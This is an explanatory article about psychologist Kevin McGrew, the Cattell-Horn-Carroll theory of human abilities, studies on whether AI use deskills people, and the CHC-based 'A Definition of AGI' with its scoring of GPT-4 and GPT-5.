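# Kevin McGrew on artificial intelligence and human intelligence testing

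## McGrew, his blog and the theory of abilities he works from

Kevin McGrew is an American educational psychologist who studies the structure of human intelligence and builds tests to measure it. He is a principal author of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in a hierarchy, and of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, which psychologists give individually to children and adults. He became interested in AI late in his career and has written little about it. His views on it matter mainly because AI researchers have used CHC theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which lists McGrew among its 33 authors, draws on the theory for a scale that scores machines against a well-educated adult.

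McGrew came to test theory from work in schools. He spent 12 years as a school psychologist in Iowa and Minnesota and received a doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 1989, according to *Kevin McGrew, PhD*, a profile from APA Division 16, the school psychology division of the American Psychological Association. In an interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, McGrew said that job, which he held in the early years of federal special education, led him into the testing business. He was a professor at St. Cloud State University from 1990 to 2000, and from 1998 he directed the Institute for Applied Psychometrics, a private research organisation that he founded, according to *K. McGrew CV* (McGrew, 2011). By then he had long worked with the test author Richard Woodcock. For the 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson, he did most of the statistical analysis and calculated the norms,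 which are the scores of a representative sample that psychologists compare an individual's score against.

Since 2009 he has also advised courts in death penalty cases where the defendant may have an intellectual disability. *Meet Dr. Kevin McGrew, PHD*, the biography on his web portal MindHub, lists his current university post as adjunct research professor at Minnesota's Institute for Community Integration.

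### IQ's Corner

McGrew's blog is titled *Intelligent Insights on Intelligence Theories and Tests*, but he and his readers call it IQ's Corner. By 2008 he was running it alongside a second blog, on the brain's sense of time, and he later added a third, on intellectual disability and the death penalty. MindHub's *Intelligence Theory* page describes IQ's Corner as his main outlet for research reports and updates.

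Most of the material on McGrew's blog is other people's work. McGrew (2008) described his routine in a post of 23 November titled "Mobile blogging, iPhone blogging, iBlogging: What, Why, How". He followed more than 70 other blogs, often faced 200 to 300 unread posts, and sometimes deleted them all. With an iPhone he could skim them while waiting in line and forward a link to his own blog in under a minute. He admitted that the resulting posts were short and looked messy.

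McGrew (2026) still had this habit on 13 January 2026, when he passed on a review of psychologists' digital competency with no comment beyond a standing apology for typing errors. His fuller "research alerts" have a title, a string of hashtags, and pictures of the article and its abstract. His alert of 27 December 2025 reproduced the abstract of a study in which 203 people gained about 10 IQ points each time they retook a test, and added no opinion. Such an alert suggests that an article caught his attention, but it is poor evidence that he agrees with it.

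McGrew gives more of his own opinion in some posts. On 6 January 2026 he reviewed a video on IQ testing, calling it reasonable overall but complaining that it left out CHC theory, which he described as the consensus taxonomy of human abilities. On 8 December 2025 he labelled an article on AI and personality "recommended reading", remarking that he seldom does so and explaining why he made an exception.

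### From correlated tests to a map of abilities

CHC theory starts from the finding that people who do better than average on one cognitive test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Some of the correlations are stronger than others, such as the one between two vocabulary tests compared with the one between a vocabulary test and a puzzle with rotated shapes. These differences make it possible to map cognitive abilities.

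Factor analysis is the method that turns the correlations into groups. It explains many test scores by a smaller number of unobserved variables, or factors, through the equation

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one person's test scores, in standard deviations from the average, and f is the list of that person's standings on the factors, in the same units. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each entry, called a loading, is the weight of that factor in that test. The last term, e, is the part of each score that the factors don't explain, which consists of skill specific to that test and measurement error. In the simplest version, e is unrelated to the factors, and its values for different tests are unrelated to each other.

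Take an invented battery of four tests and two factors:

| Test | Loading on a knowledge factor | Loading on a reasoning factor |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 |
| General information | 0.7 | 0 |
| Number series | 0 | 0.8 |
| Pattern rules | 0 | 0.6 |

A person who is one standard deviation above average in knowledge and half a standard deviation below average in reasoning has an expected vocabulary score of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and an expected number series score of 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. Suppose the two factors correlate at 0.5 across the whole sample. Vocabulary and general information then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. In practice, the analyst starts with the six correlations among the four tests and looks for loadings and a factor correlation that reproduce them.

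The 0.5 between the factors itself calls for an explanation, and the analyst can repeat the procedure one level up, with a general factor, g, behind both. If each factor loads on g at about 0.71, the product is 0.5. (So is 1.0 × 0.5. Two factors cannot settle the matter, which is one reason real analyses use many more.)

Repeating the step gives CHC theory its three levels. The study *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* puts more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, about ten broad abilities above them, and g at the top. A narrow ability is a specific skill such as induction, which means discovering a rule from examples. Induction, deduction and quantitative reasoning all belong to the broad ability of fluid reasoning. A later version of the theory, described in the 2026 review *Giftedness*, has 16 broad abilities.

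Ten of these abilities cover most of what the major batteries test. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) sorted tests from the third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson under these ten abilities, and the table lists one of those tests for each.

| Broad ability | Example task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Work out the rule that sets some coloured shapes apart from others (Concept Formation) |
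| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Say where people find a given object or what they do with it (General Information) |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Repeat a string of digits backwards (Numbers Reversed) |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Learn the names of unfamiliar cartoon creatures (Memory for Names) |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Name as many things of one kind as possible in a short time (Retrieval Fluency) |
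| Visual processing (Gv) | Pick out the rotated copies of a block pattern (Block Rotation) |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Hear the separate sounds of a word and say the whole word (Sound Blending) |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Circle the two matching numbers in each row, against the clock (Visual Matching) |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Solve practical arithmetic problems (Applied Problems) |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Read single letters and words aloud (Letter-Word Identification) |

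Every loading in such an analysis comes from differences among people. John Carroll, the second C in CHC theory, thought that two tests that load on different factors probably draw on different mental processes. He was much more hesitant to conclude from their loadings that two tests on the same factor draw on the same process.

### Three theorists under one name

The three people the theory is named after disagreed about general intelligence, or g. Raymond Cattell was a student of Charles Spearman, who had proposed g as a general capacity for seeing relations and speculated that it reflected a kind of mental energy. Cattell replaced g with several general capacities, including fluid intelligence, used for new problems, and crystallized intelligence, built up from experience. John Horn extended this scheme into a longer list of broad abilities and rejected g entirely, because he considered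 it a statistical abstraction that matched nothing in the brain. Carroll reanalysed the field's accumulated data in a 1993 book, *Human Cognitive Abilities*, and arranged the results in three strata with g at the top. He suspected g had a biological basis, but conceded in later work that it might be a mathematical artifact.

McGrew's own part was to synthesize and promote the theory. In 1997 he published a framework that merged the Cattell-Horn and Carroll schemes for interpreting tests. Woodcock settled the joint name with Horn and Carroll in 1999 because the teams working on the third Woodcock-Johnson and the fifth Stanford-Binet, both for the same publisher, needed a common vocabulary. McGrew likens the union to an arranged marriage. His 2009 editorial in the journal *Intelligence* brought the name into research and became the journal's most cited article for 2008 to 2015.

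Both Horn and Carroll came to dislike the label. McGrew spent a week working with Carroll in Alaska in May 2003, a little over a month before Carroll died, and promised to help correct the impression that Cattell, Horn and Carroll had formally agreed. He kept the promise twenty years later, when he conceded that the 2009 editorial had not been explicit enough and recommended that psychologists use the plural, "CHC theories". The recommendation has had little effect. The AGI paper and McGrew's own blog both refer to a single CHC theory.

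McGrew repeatedly distinguishes two meanings of g, and this distinction underlies the dispute over it. *Psychometric g* is the factor that accounts for the largest share of what a set of tests has in common, and anyone with suitable data can extract it. *Theoretical g* is the still unidentified thing in the brain that produces that factor. McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, compare psychometric g to horsepower. Horsepower is a real and useful number, but it summarizes how an engine's fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems work together and doesn't correspond to any single part.

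### How much is left after g

Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued against CHC theory in a 2019 article, one of two works that Hendrycks and colleagues cite on the theory's strengths and limitations. Their main objection is that the evidence for many separate abilities is weak once g is accounted for. Canivez and like-minded researchers usually examine this with a bifactor model, in which each test loads directly on g and also on one broad factor that is independent of g. They find that g accounts for most of the common variance. In their view, what remains is too little to measure reliably in an individual and adds almost nothing to predictions of school achievement. They have urged psychologists to stop interpreting broad scores and to rely on the overall IQ.

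This is hard to dismiss given McGrew's own results. He analysed 46 Woodcock-Johnson tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, with Carroll in 2003 and again with newer software in 2022. The final model had g and ten broad factors, and 35 of the 46 tests loaded on g at 0.50 or more. In a bifactor model, the square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that belongs to the factor. Concept Formation loaded on fluid reasoning at 0.54, so a substantial share of its variance, about 29%, was fluid reasoning apart from g. Analysis-Synthesis, a deductive test of the same broad ability, loaded at 0.18, which is about 3% of its variance. In a supplementary analysis that placed g above the broad factors, fluid reasoning loaded on g at 0.83 and comprehension-knowledge at 0.89, so g accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the differences between people on those two abilities.

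McGrew reads the analysis as support for Carroll's model, with a strong g and real broad abilities beneath it. That reading is fair, but the same table also supports much of the critics' case, because some broad abilities are clearly distinct from g in a few tests and barely detectable in others.

McGrew had replied more fully to the Canivez group a month earlier, in the network paper. He and his colleagues object that a bifactor model assumes a dominant g, so the small part left to the broad abilities is partly a product of the method. They point to other studies, by Timothy Keith, Matthew Reynolds and others, in which g acts on the broad abilities and these act on the tests. In those models, some broad abilities still directly affect reading or mathematics beyond the effect of g. McGrew co-wrote several such studies, including one on reading published in 2007.

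McGrew and colleagues also propose replacing both camps' models with psychometric networks, which have no g. Each test in a network is a point, and the line between two tests is their correlation after the analyst removes what they share with all the others. In the fourth edition's norm sample for ages 9 to 19, the tests still clustered largely by CHC broad ability, with working memory and the control of attention near the centre. In a smaller analysis of 670 adolescents in the Carroll paper, fluid reasoning was at the centre, ahead of working memory and processing speed.

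The networks are good evidence that the broad groupings do not depend on one statistical technique. They are weaker evidence against the critics' practical complaint that one child's separate scores may not be dependable enough to act on. McGrew and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much a broad score must add to prediction to be worth including.

Critics also say the relationship between CHC theory and the Woodcock-Johnson is circular, because the test authors designed the tests to fit the theory and then used data from those tests to confirm it. McGrew largely accepts this for the early years but calls the criticism "now moot", since the theory belongs to the whole field. That is a weak answer, because a circular argument stays circular however many people adopt it. He has a better one in a study of six different batteries, with more than 3,900 people, which supported the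 CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. His own 46-test analysis doesn't answer the criticism, since all its tests come from the Woodcock-Johnson.

### McGrew's interests

The charge of circularity is also a reason to ask what McGrew stands to gain. The fifth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson appeared in February 2025. *WJ V Technical Abstract*, by LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, describes a system that measures g, specific cognitive abilities, oral language and academic achievement from age 4 to past 90. On 10 December 2025 McGrew posted an independent review of the test's cognitive battery and attached a statement of his interests. According to the review, the psychometric evidence is robust, though less convincing for children under six.

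McGrew is the fifth edition's senior author and earns nothing from its sales, because the publisher now pays authors for their work before publication. He still receives royalties on the fourth edition. He has no contract for features the publisher may add to the fifth. He acknowledged that his long history with the tests and his professional reputation could create a non-financial conflict of interest.

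That last interest goes beyond test sales, since a definition of AGI built on CHC theory adds to the theory's standing. Despite this interest, he argued in a 2022 article that school psychologists should stop giving a complete intelligence battery to nearly every child referred for a learning problem, and should pay more attention to motivation. Several weeks before a post of 7 January 2026, he checked the article's citations and found 28, most of them from outside school psychology.

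## What McGrew has written about AI, human abilities and testing practice

McGrew's main statement on AI and human abilities is one paragraph of a blog post. On 8 December 2025, about two months after the appearance of *A Definition of AGI*, which lists him as an author, McGrew recommended an article on how AI will change human personality. He called himself "relatively new to the fast-moving AI movement". He wrote that, as an educational psychologist, he wanted to know which cognitive abilities, particularly CHC abilities, may become "skilled" or "deskilled" as people rely more on AI.

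He didn't answer the question. He recommended the article because it was free to read and because he thought it reasoned well about what is still unknown, including the possible benefits. He also changed its title in his heading, adding "and Intelligence" after "Personality", which brings the subject closer to his own field, and "May?" after "Will", which makes the forecast less certain.

### Mayer's forecast

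The article, *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is by John D. Mayer, a psychologist at the University of New Hampshire known for his work on "personal intelligence", the ability to understand personality in oneself and others. Mayer (2025) offers a theory and supports it with published research on how earlier technologies changed people, how people now deal with AI, and how use and disuse affect cognitive skills.

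Mayer argues that people change as they form new habits, and that AI encourages several. Someone who lets a chatbot coach them through every awkward conversation may lose social skill, and someone who turns to one for company may spend less time with people. Workers who hand tasks to AI may produce better work while their own cognitive skills decline. Mayer expects these changes to alter how people see themselves.

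Mayer explained the cognitive part more simply in an interview with his university, UNH's *What Should Users Make of New Google AI Tool?* (2026). He said that skills need practice, so people who repeatedly ask AI to think for them risk losing skill in whatever they delegate, whether reading, writing or planning. He had asked an AI for holiday ideas, then asked someone at his gym the same question. He enjoyed the conversation and got more useful advice from it.

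Long-standing research supports the idea that skills fade without practice. How far AI use will cause this, in which skills and for whom, is still conjecture. Mayer proposes that psychologists find out by classifying how people use AI and relating those uses to measures of personality. Because this is still a plan for research, McGrew's "May?" is more fitting than Mayer's "Will".

### Learned skills and basic abilities

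In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) partly answer McGrew's question, although they don't use CHC theory. They separate learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as working memory, that people use in almost any task. They expect that people who offload a skill entirely to AI will learn it less well or lose it. They think basic abilities may decline less, because these are so hard to change. In years of research on cognitive training, people have improved on the tasks they practised and on little else.

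In CHC terms, this would put quantitative knowledge (Gq), reading and writing (Grw) and comprehension-knowledge (Gc) at most risk, and working memory (Gwm) at less risk. A gap in the argument is that an ability that resists improvement may still decline. Cash and colleagues also acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and a child who has a chatbot do the schoolwork misses part of the schooling.

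### What people can do once the AI is gone

To test for deskilling, researchers have to measure how people perform without the tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that did this, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, participants worked through a series of fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension. The table shows results for the final three problems.

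| Task | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could easily solve three with an AI's help. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people on problems solved before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

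In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. The groups had started out about equal, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the harm.

The fraction problems are relevant to Gq and the reading passages to Grw, but neither result shows that the ability itself fell. CHC abilities are fairly stable differences between people that show up across many tests, so three problems given minutes after people lose access to a helper cannot measure a lasting change in them. Effort also matters. In each experiment, the extra skipped problems equal roughly half of the shortfall in solved ones, so up to half of the apparent loss could come from people giving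 up on problems they were able to solve.

A field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students gives stronger evidence on Gq, because it measured the learning of new mathematics. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, report that unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. On the exam, without the tutor, the same students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely removed this gap. The students had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, which some researchers call "never-skilling".

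The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before an AI detection tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. Visual processing (Gv) is the closest CHC ability, but spotting adenomas is a trained professional skill, so a decline in it would be weak evidence of a general decline in Gv.

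Only one of these studies used an intelligence test. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) gave 30 adults four subtests of the WAIS-III, a standard adult battery, before and after eight sessions of puzzles, trivia and reading over four weeks. Half of the participants used ChatGPT in the sessions. This group did better on several of the tasks, but its test scores changed no differently from the control group's. Among the subtests, Vocabulary and Similarities (which asks what two words have in common) bear on Gc, and Arithmetic draws on both quantitative reasoning and working memory.

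This study's design suits McGrew's question, but its sample is far too small to answer it. With 15 people in a group, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, much larger than anyone would expect from four weeks of puzzles. The study also can't show whether fluid reasoning changed, because participants took the matrix reasoning test only at the start.

### Evidence that AI can build knowledge

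McGrew asked about skilling as well as deskilling, and there is evidence for skilling too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They allowed half the students to use AI, and about 70% of those did. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the control group. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations).

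The gain is in factual knowledge and understanding, which belong to Gc, though a short quiz on one topic covers very little of that ability. Most of the AI users asked ChatGPT to explain things. The 9% who had it do the work submitted much better essays than the control group, but had no advantage a week later when they wrote unaided. The experiment also held study time roughly constant, whereas at home a student who has a finished essay after ten minutes can stop. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

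The two sets of results are compatible, because people who use AI to understand something tend to keep what they learn, while those who use it to avoid the work tend to do worse without it. Most of the evidence covers minutes to weeks, as Riva and colleagues point out, while Mayer's forecast and McGrew's question are about years.

### Motivation and selective testing

Before he wrote about AI, McGrew made an argument relevant to the skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments. His 2022 article in the *Canadian Journal of School Psychology* proposed the Cognitive-Affective-Motivation Model of Learning (CAMML), which combines CHC abilities with personality and motivation. It builds on the educational psychologist Richard Snow's idea of aptitude, meaning a student's readiness to learn in a particular subject. That readiness includes cognitive abilities as well as whether the student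 wants to learn, commits to doing so, and can manage their own effort.

This is why McGrew opposes routine use of full intelligence batteries. He expected regulations and advocacy groups for particular disabilities to be obstacles, but thought the greatest would be the "inertia of tradition". When he returned to the article on 7 January 2026, he conceded that his approach had not caught on among school psychologists and might never do so.

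Although none of this was about AI, it helps in interpreting the AI studies, because a student used to instant answers may score badly on a test for lack of persistence. In a research alert that same week, McGrew shared an article on a similar idea and called it thought-provoking. It argues that two children with the same capacity for self-control can perform differently because one has formed the habit of using it. A psychologist who gives more cognitive tests to a child without that habit may collect more low scores without learning why.

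### What a decline would do to test scores

If AI use did lower an ability across the population, psychologists could easily misread the resulting scores, because each set of norms comes from one particular period. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI use lowered the average on one arithmetic subtest by 0.2 standard deviations. That is the size of the gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, although nobody has shown that the gap lasts. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the drop is

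0.2 × 15 = 3 points

A person at the new average would score 97 on the old norms, at about the 42nd percentile. If the publisher then collected new norms, the same performance would score 100, even though the person was no better at arithmetic, and the new norms would hide the decline. To detect it, researchers would have to give the old items to a new representative sample and compare the new results with the old.

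A three-point drift on one subtest is well within ordinary measurement error for an individual, but the same drift in a full IQ score could matter in court. Courts often treat a score of about 70 as a dividing line for intellectual disability, and a score of 72 on new norms would be 69 on the old ones. On 12 December 2025 McGrew posted about *Hamm v. Smith*, a death penalty case in which the US Supreme Court had just heard arguments on how to treat several IQ scores from one person.

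### AI in psychologists' own work

McGrew has also passed on other people's work about AI as a tool for psychologists. His alert of 10 December 2025 reproduced the abstract of a guide to AI tools for systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and combine all the studies on a question. Of the 282 tools compiled for the guide, 7 met its standards for qualities such as transparency and accessibility. McGrew added no opinion. Neither this alert nor the digital competency review he forwarded in January 2026 shows what he thinks about using AI to score tests or write reports. The cognitive battery of the fifth Woodcock-Johnson is now entirely digital and is administered and scored on the publisher's online platform, but digital scoring does not necessarily involve AI.

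Deskilling could affect people who give tests as well as those who take them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that psychologists who rely on AI both to do their work and to feel confident in it may get worse at monitoring their own thinking. They might then be unable to explain a clinical decision, adapt to an unfamiliar case or teach clinical reasoning to interns.

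Some evidence on this comes from patent law. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed none on average. If trainee psychologists respond in the same way, supervisors will learn little about their progress from reports the trainees wrote with AI.

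## The definition of AGI built on CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025 because they thought people changed what they meant by AGI each time a specialized system mastered something that had seemed to need human intellect, such as mathematics or art. This made it unproductive to argue about how far away AGI was. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

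Under their definition, an AI is an AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. They modeled the definition on humans, the only existing example of general intelligence. They chose CHC theory because they consider it the best-supported account of human abilities, and because nearly all the major individually administered intelligence tests had come to follow it. An evaluator can also test the theory's narrow abilities one at a time, which helps because a system can sometimes use one strength on a broad task to cover for an ability it lacks.

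The standard is one educated person, not the combined expertise of everyone. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object to this economic standard because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people, and "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole of AI research without human help. They think such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

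### McGrew's part

McGrew is the 29th of the 33 authors and the only one whose listed affiliation is a psychometrics institute. He wrote or co-wrote four of the five works that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as the basis for using CHC theory. Their diagram of how the ten abilities fit together is based on a 2018 working paper by McGrew and W. Joel Schneider, and one of their sample picture puzzles comes from the third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson.

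His published work clearly shaped the framework. The paper doesn't list individual contributions, so it is unknown whether he also helped adapt the tests or set the weights. Web searches turn up no post, interview or thread in which he describes the project. The Center for AI Safety named seven of the authors when it announced the paper in *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, but not McGrew.

### Ten abilities

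The framework has ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points out of 100. For each ability, the table gives the closest CHC broad ability, according to the paper's appendix, and the skills that Hendrycks and colleagues added for machines.

| Ability in the AGI paper | Closest CHC broad ability | Added for machines |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) and domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | None |
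| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | None |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | None |
| Working memory | Working memory (Gwm) | None |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning efficiency (Gl) | None |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Avoiding hallucination (4 points) |
| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | Generating images and video (3 points) |
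| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | Synthesized voice (3 points) |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs), reaction and decision speed (Gt) and, less closely, psychomotor speed (Gps) | None |

A model hallucinates when it presents invented facts as true. One sample question asks for the strategy behind Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. The appendix lists no CHC ability for avoiding hallucination or for the quality of a synthesized voice. It links image generation to a narrow ability called imagery, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable. A model computes a picture, while a person imagines it and often needs tools to put anything complicated on paper. The researchers included the task because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images an important part of general intelligence today.

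The definition leaves out touch and movement because it is meant to measure a mind and not its sensors or limbs. It does give one point, under speed, for moving a pointer, which an AI can do with a virtual mouse. Social skill has no category of its own. Recognizing emotion in faces falls under visual processing, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, falls under on-the-spot reasoning.

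### Grading by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples rather than prescribing a fixed test. Anyone can then grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. For many tasks they suggest a threshold on an existing test. A system earns both points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, provided it has not memorized the answers. To earn the one point for adaptation, it must make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to discover an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes.

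This makes the score harder to inflate by training on one dataset, and evaluators can rephrase questions to catch a system that has seen them before. However, two graders may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this drawback and leave readers to judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

The grading is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Induction is worth four points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver finds the rule behind a grid of shapes. Two points are for puzzles shown as pictures and two for puzzles described in words. In each format, a system gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores and two for reaching the 90th. A university graduate at the 75th percentile in both formats would therefore get only two of the four points. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level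 algebra and multivariate calculus.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. They give no total for any human, so nobody knows how far below 100% a typical graduate would fall. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and that some assume American culture. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that the definition also leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

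### The scores of October 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
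| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

The Center for AI Safety and others have also given GPT-5's total as 58%. That figure includes 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores for that ability add up to 4.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from tasks with images or sound, which Hendrycks and colleagues judged GPT-4 unable to handle at all. Most of the rest came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucination, which require an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions answered without internet search.

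GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term memory storage. They could refer back to earlier text within a conversation, but their weights did not change as they were used, so nothing carried over to the next one. In one task, the evaluator introduces several fictional people, then asks about their hobbies after the AI has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In others, the AI has to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeat a phone number, or keep following a user's style preferences a week later. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools switched off.

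Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. They consider giving a model a very long text to work from an inefficient workaround that fails when a task takes days or weeks. As one remedy, they suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

### One total or ten scores

The AGI Score is a simple sum. It equals the average of the ten abilities when each is expressed as a percentage of its maximum, which for GPT-5 gives

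(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

The equal weights do not come from CHC theory. In people, fluid reasoning tests strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which could justify giving reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this necessarily holds for AI, so they weighted every ability equally and acknowledged that other schemes could be reasonable. If memory storage counted twice, GPT-5 would score 570 / 11, or about 52%. Without the three skills added for machines, it would have 53 of 90 points, or about 59%.

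*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the origin of CHC theory, which was independent of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests. This distinction matters because decades of evidence for CHC theory in people do not show that 57% is the right score for GPT-5.

A sum also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' own view of intelligence. Like McGrew, they compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, but they add that the weakest part ultimately limits it. They acknowledge that a system could score 90%, with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage, yet be severely limited by its amnesia. They therefore advise evaluators to report the whole cognitive profile and not only the total.

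Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the formula. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the hypothetical 90% system would also get 0. This suits the engine comparison, but it makes the result extremely sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If GPT-5 earned one point for memory storage, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49.

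Fourati in fact reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, because he replaced the zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from collapsing. A number a thousand times smaller would have given about 8. His preferred measure avoids relying on one kind of average by using a whole family of them:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten percentages, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Negative values of p penalize weaknesses even more. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

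His best argument is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in one ability can hold back the rest. His appeal to human testing is less convincing. He writes that a person's overall intelligence score reflects being consistently adequate across abilities, but an IQ also comes from adding up subtests, and a large vocabulary can offset slow processing. He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the two scales need not match.

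The choice of average doesn't affect the definition of AGI, because a system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100 by any of these formulas. It affects only how far other systems seem to be from AGI, which readers can judge from the ten separate scores without any formula.

### Later models and the one-year forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that an AGI Score of 100% was "unlikely in the next year", because hallucination, continual learning and other problems were unsolved. In August 2026, their website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a web search found none for newer models. Nothing contradicts the forecast, but nobody appears to have graded the newer models to confirm it.

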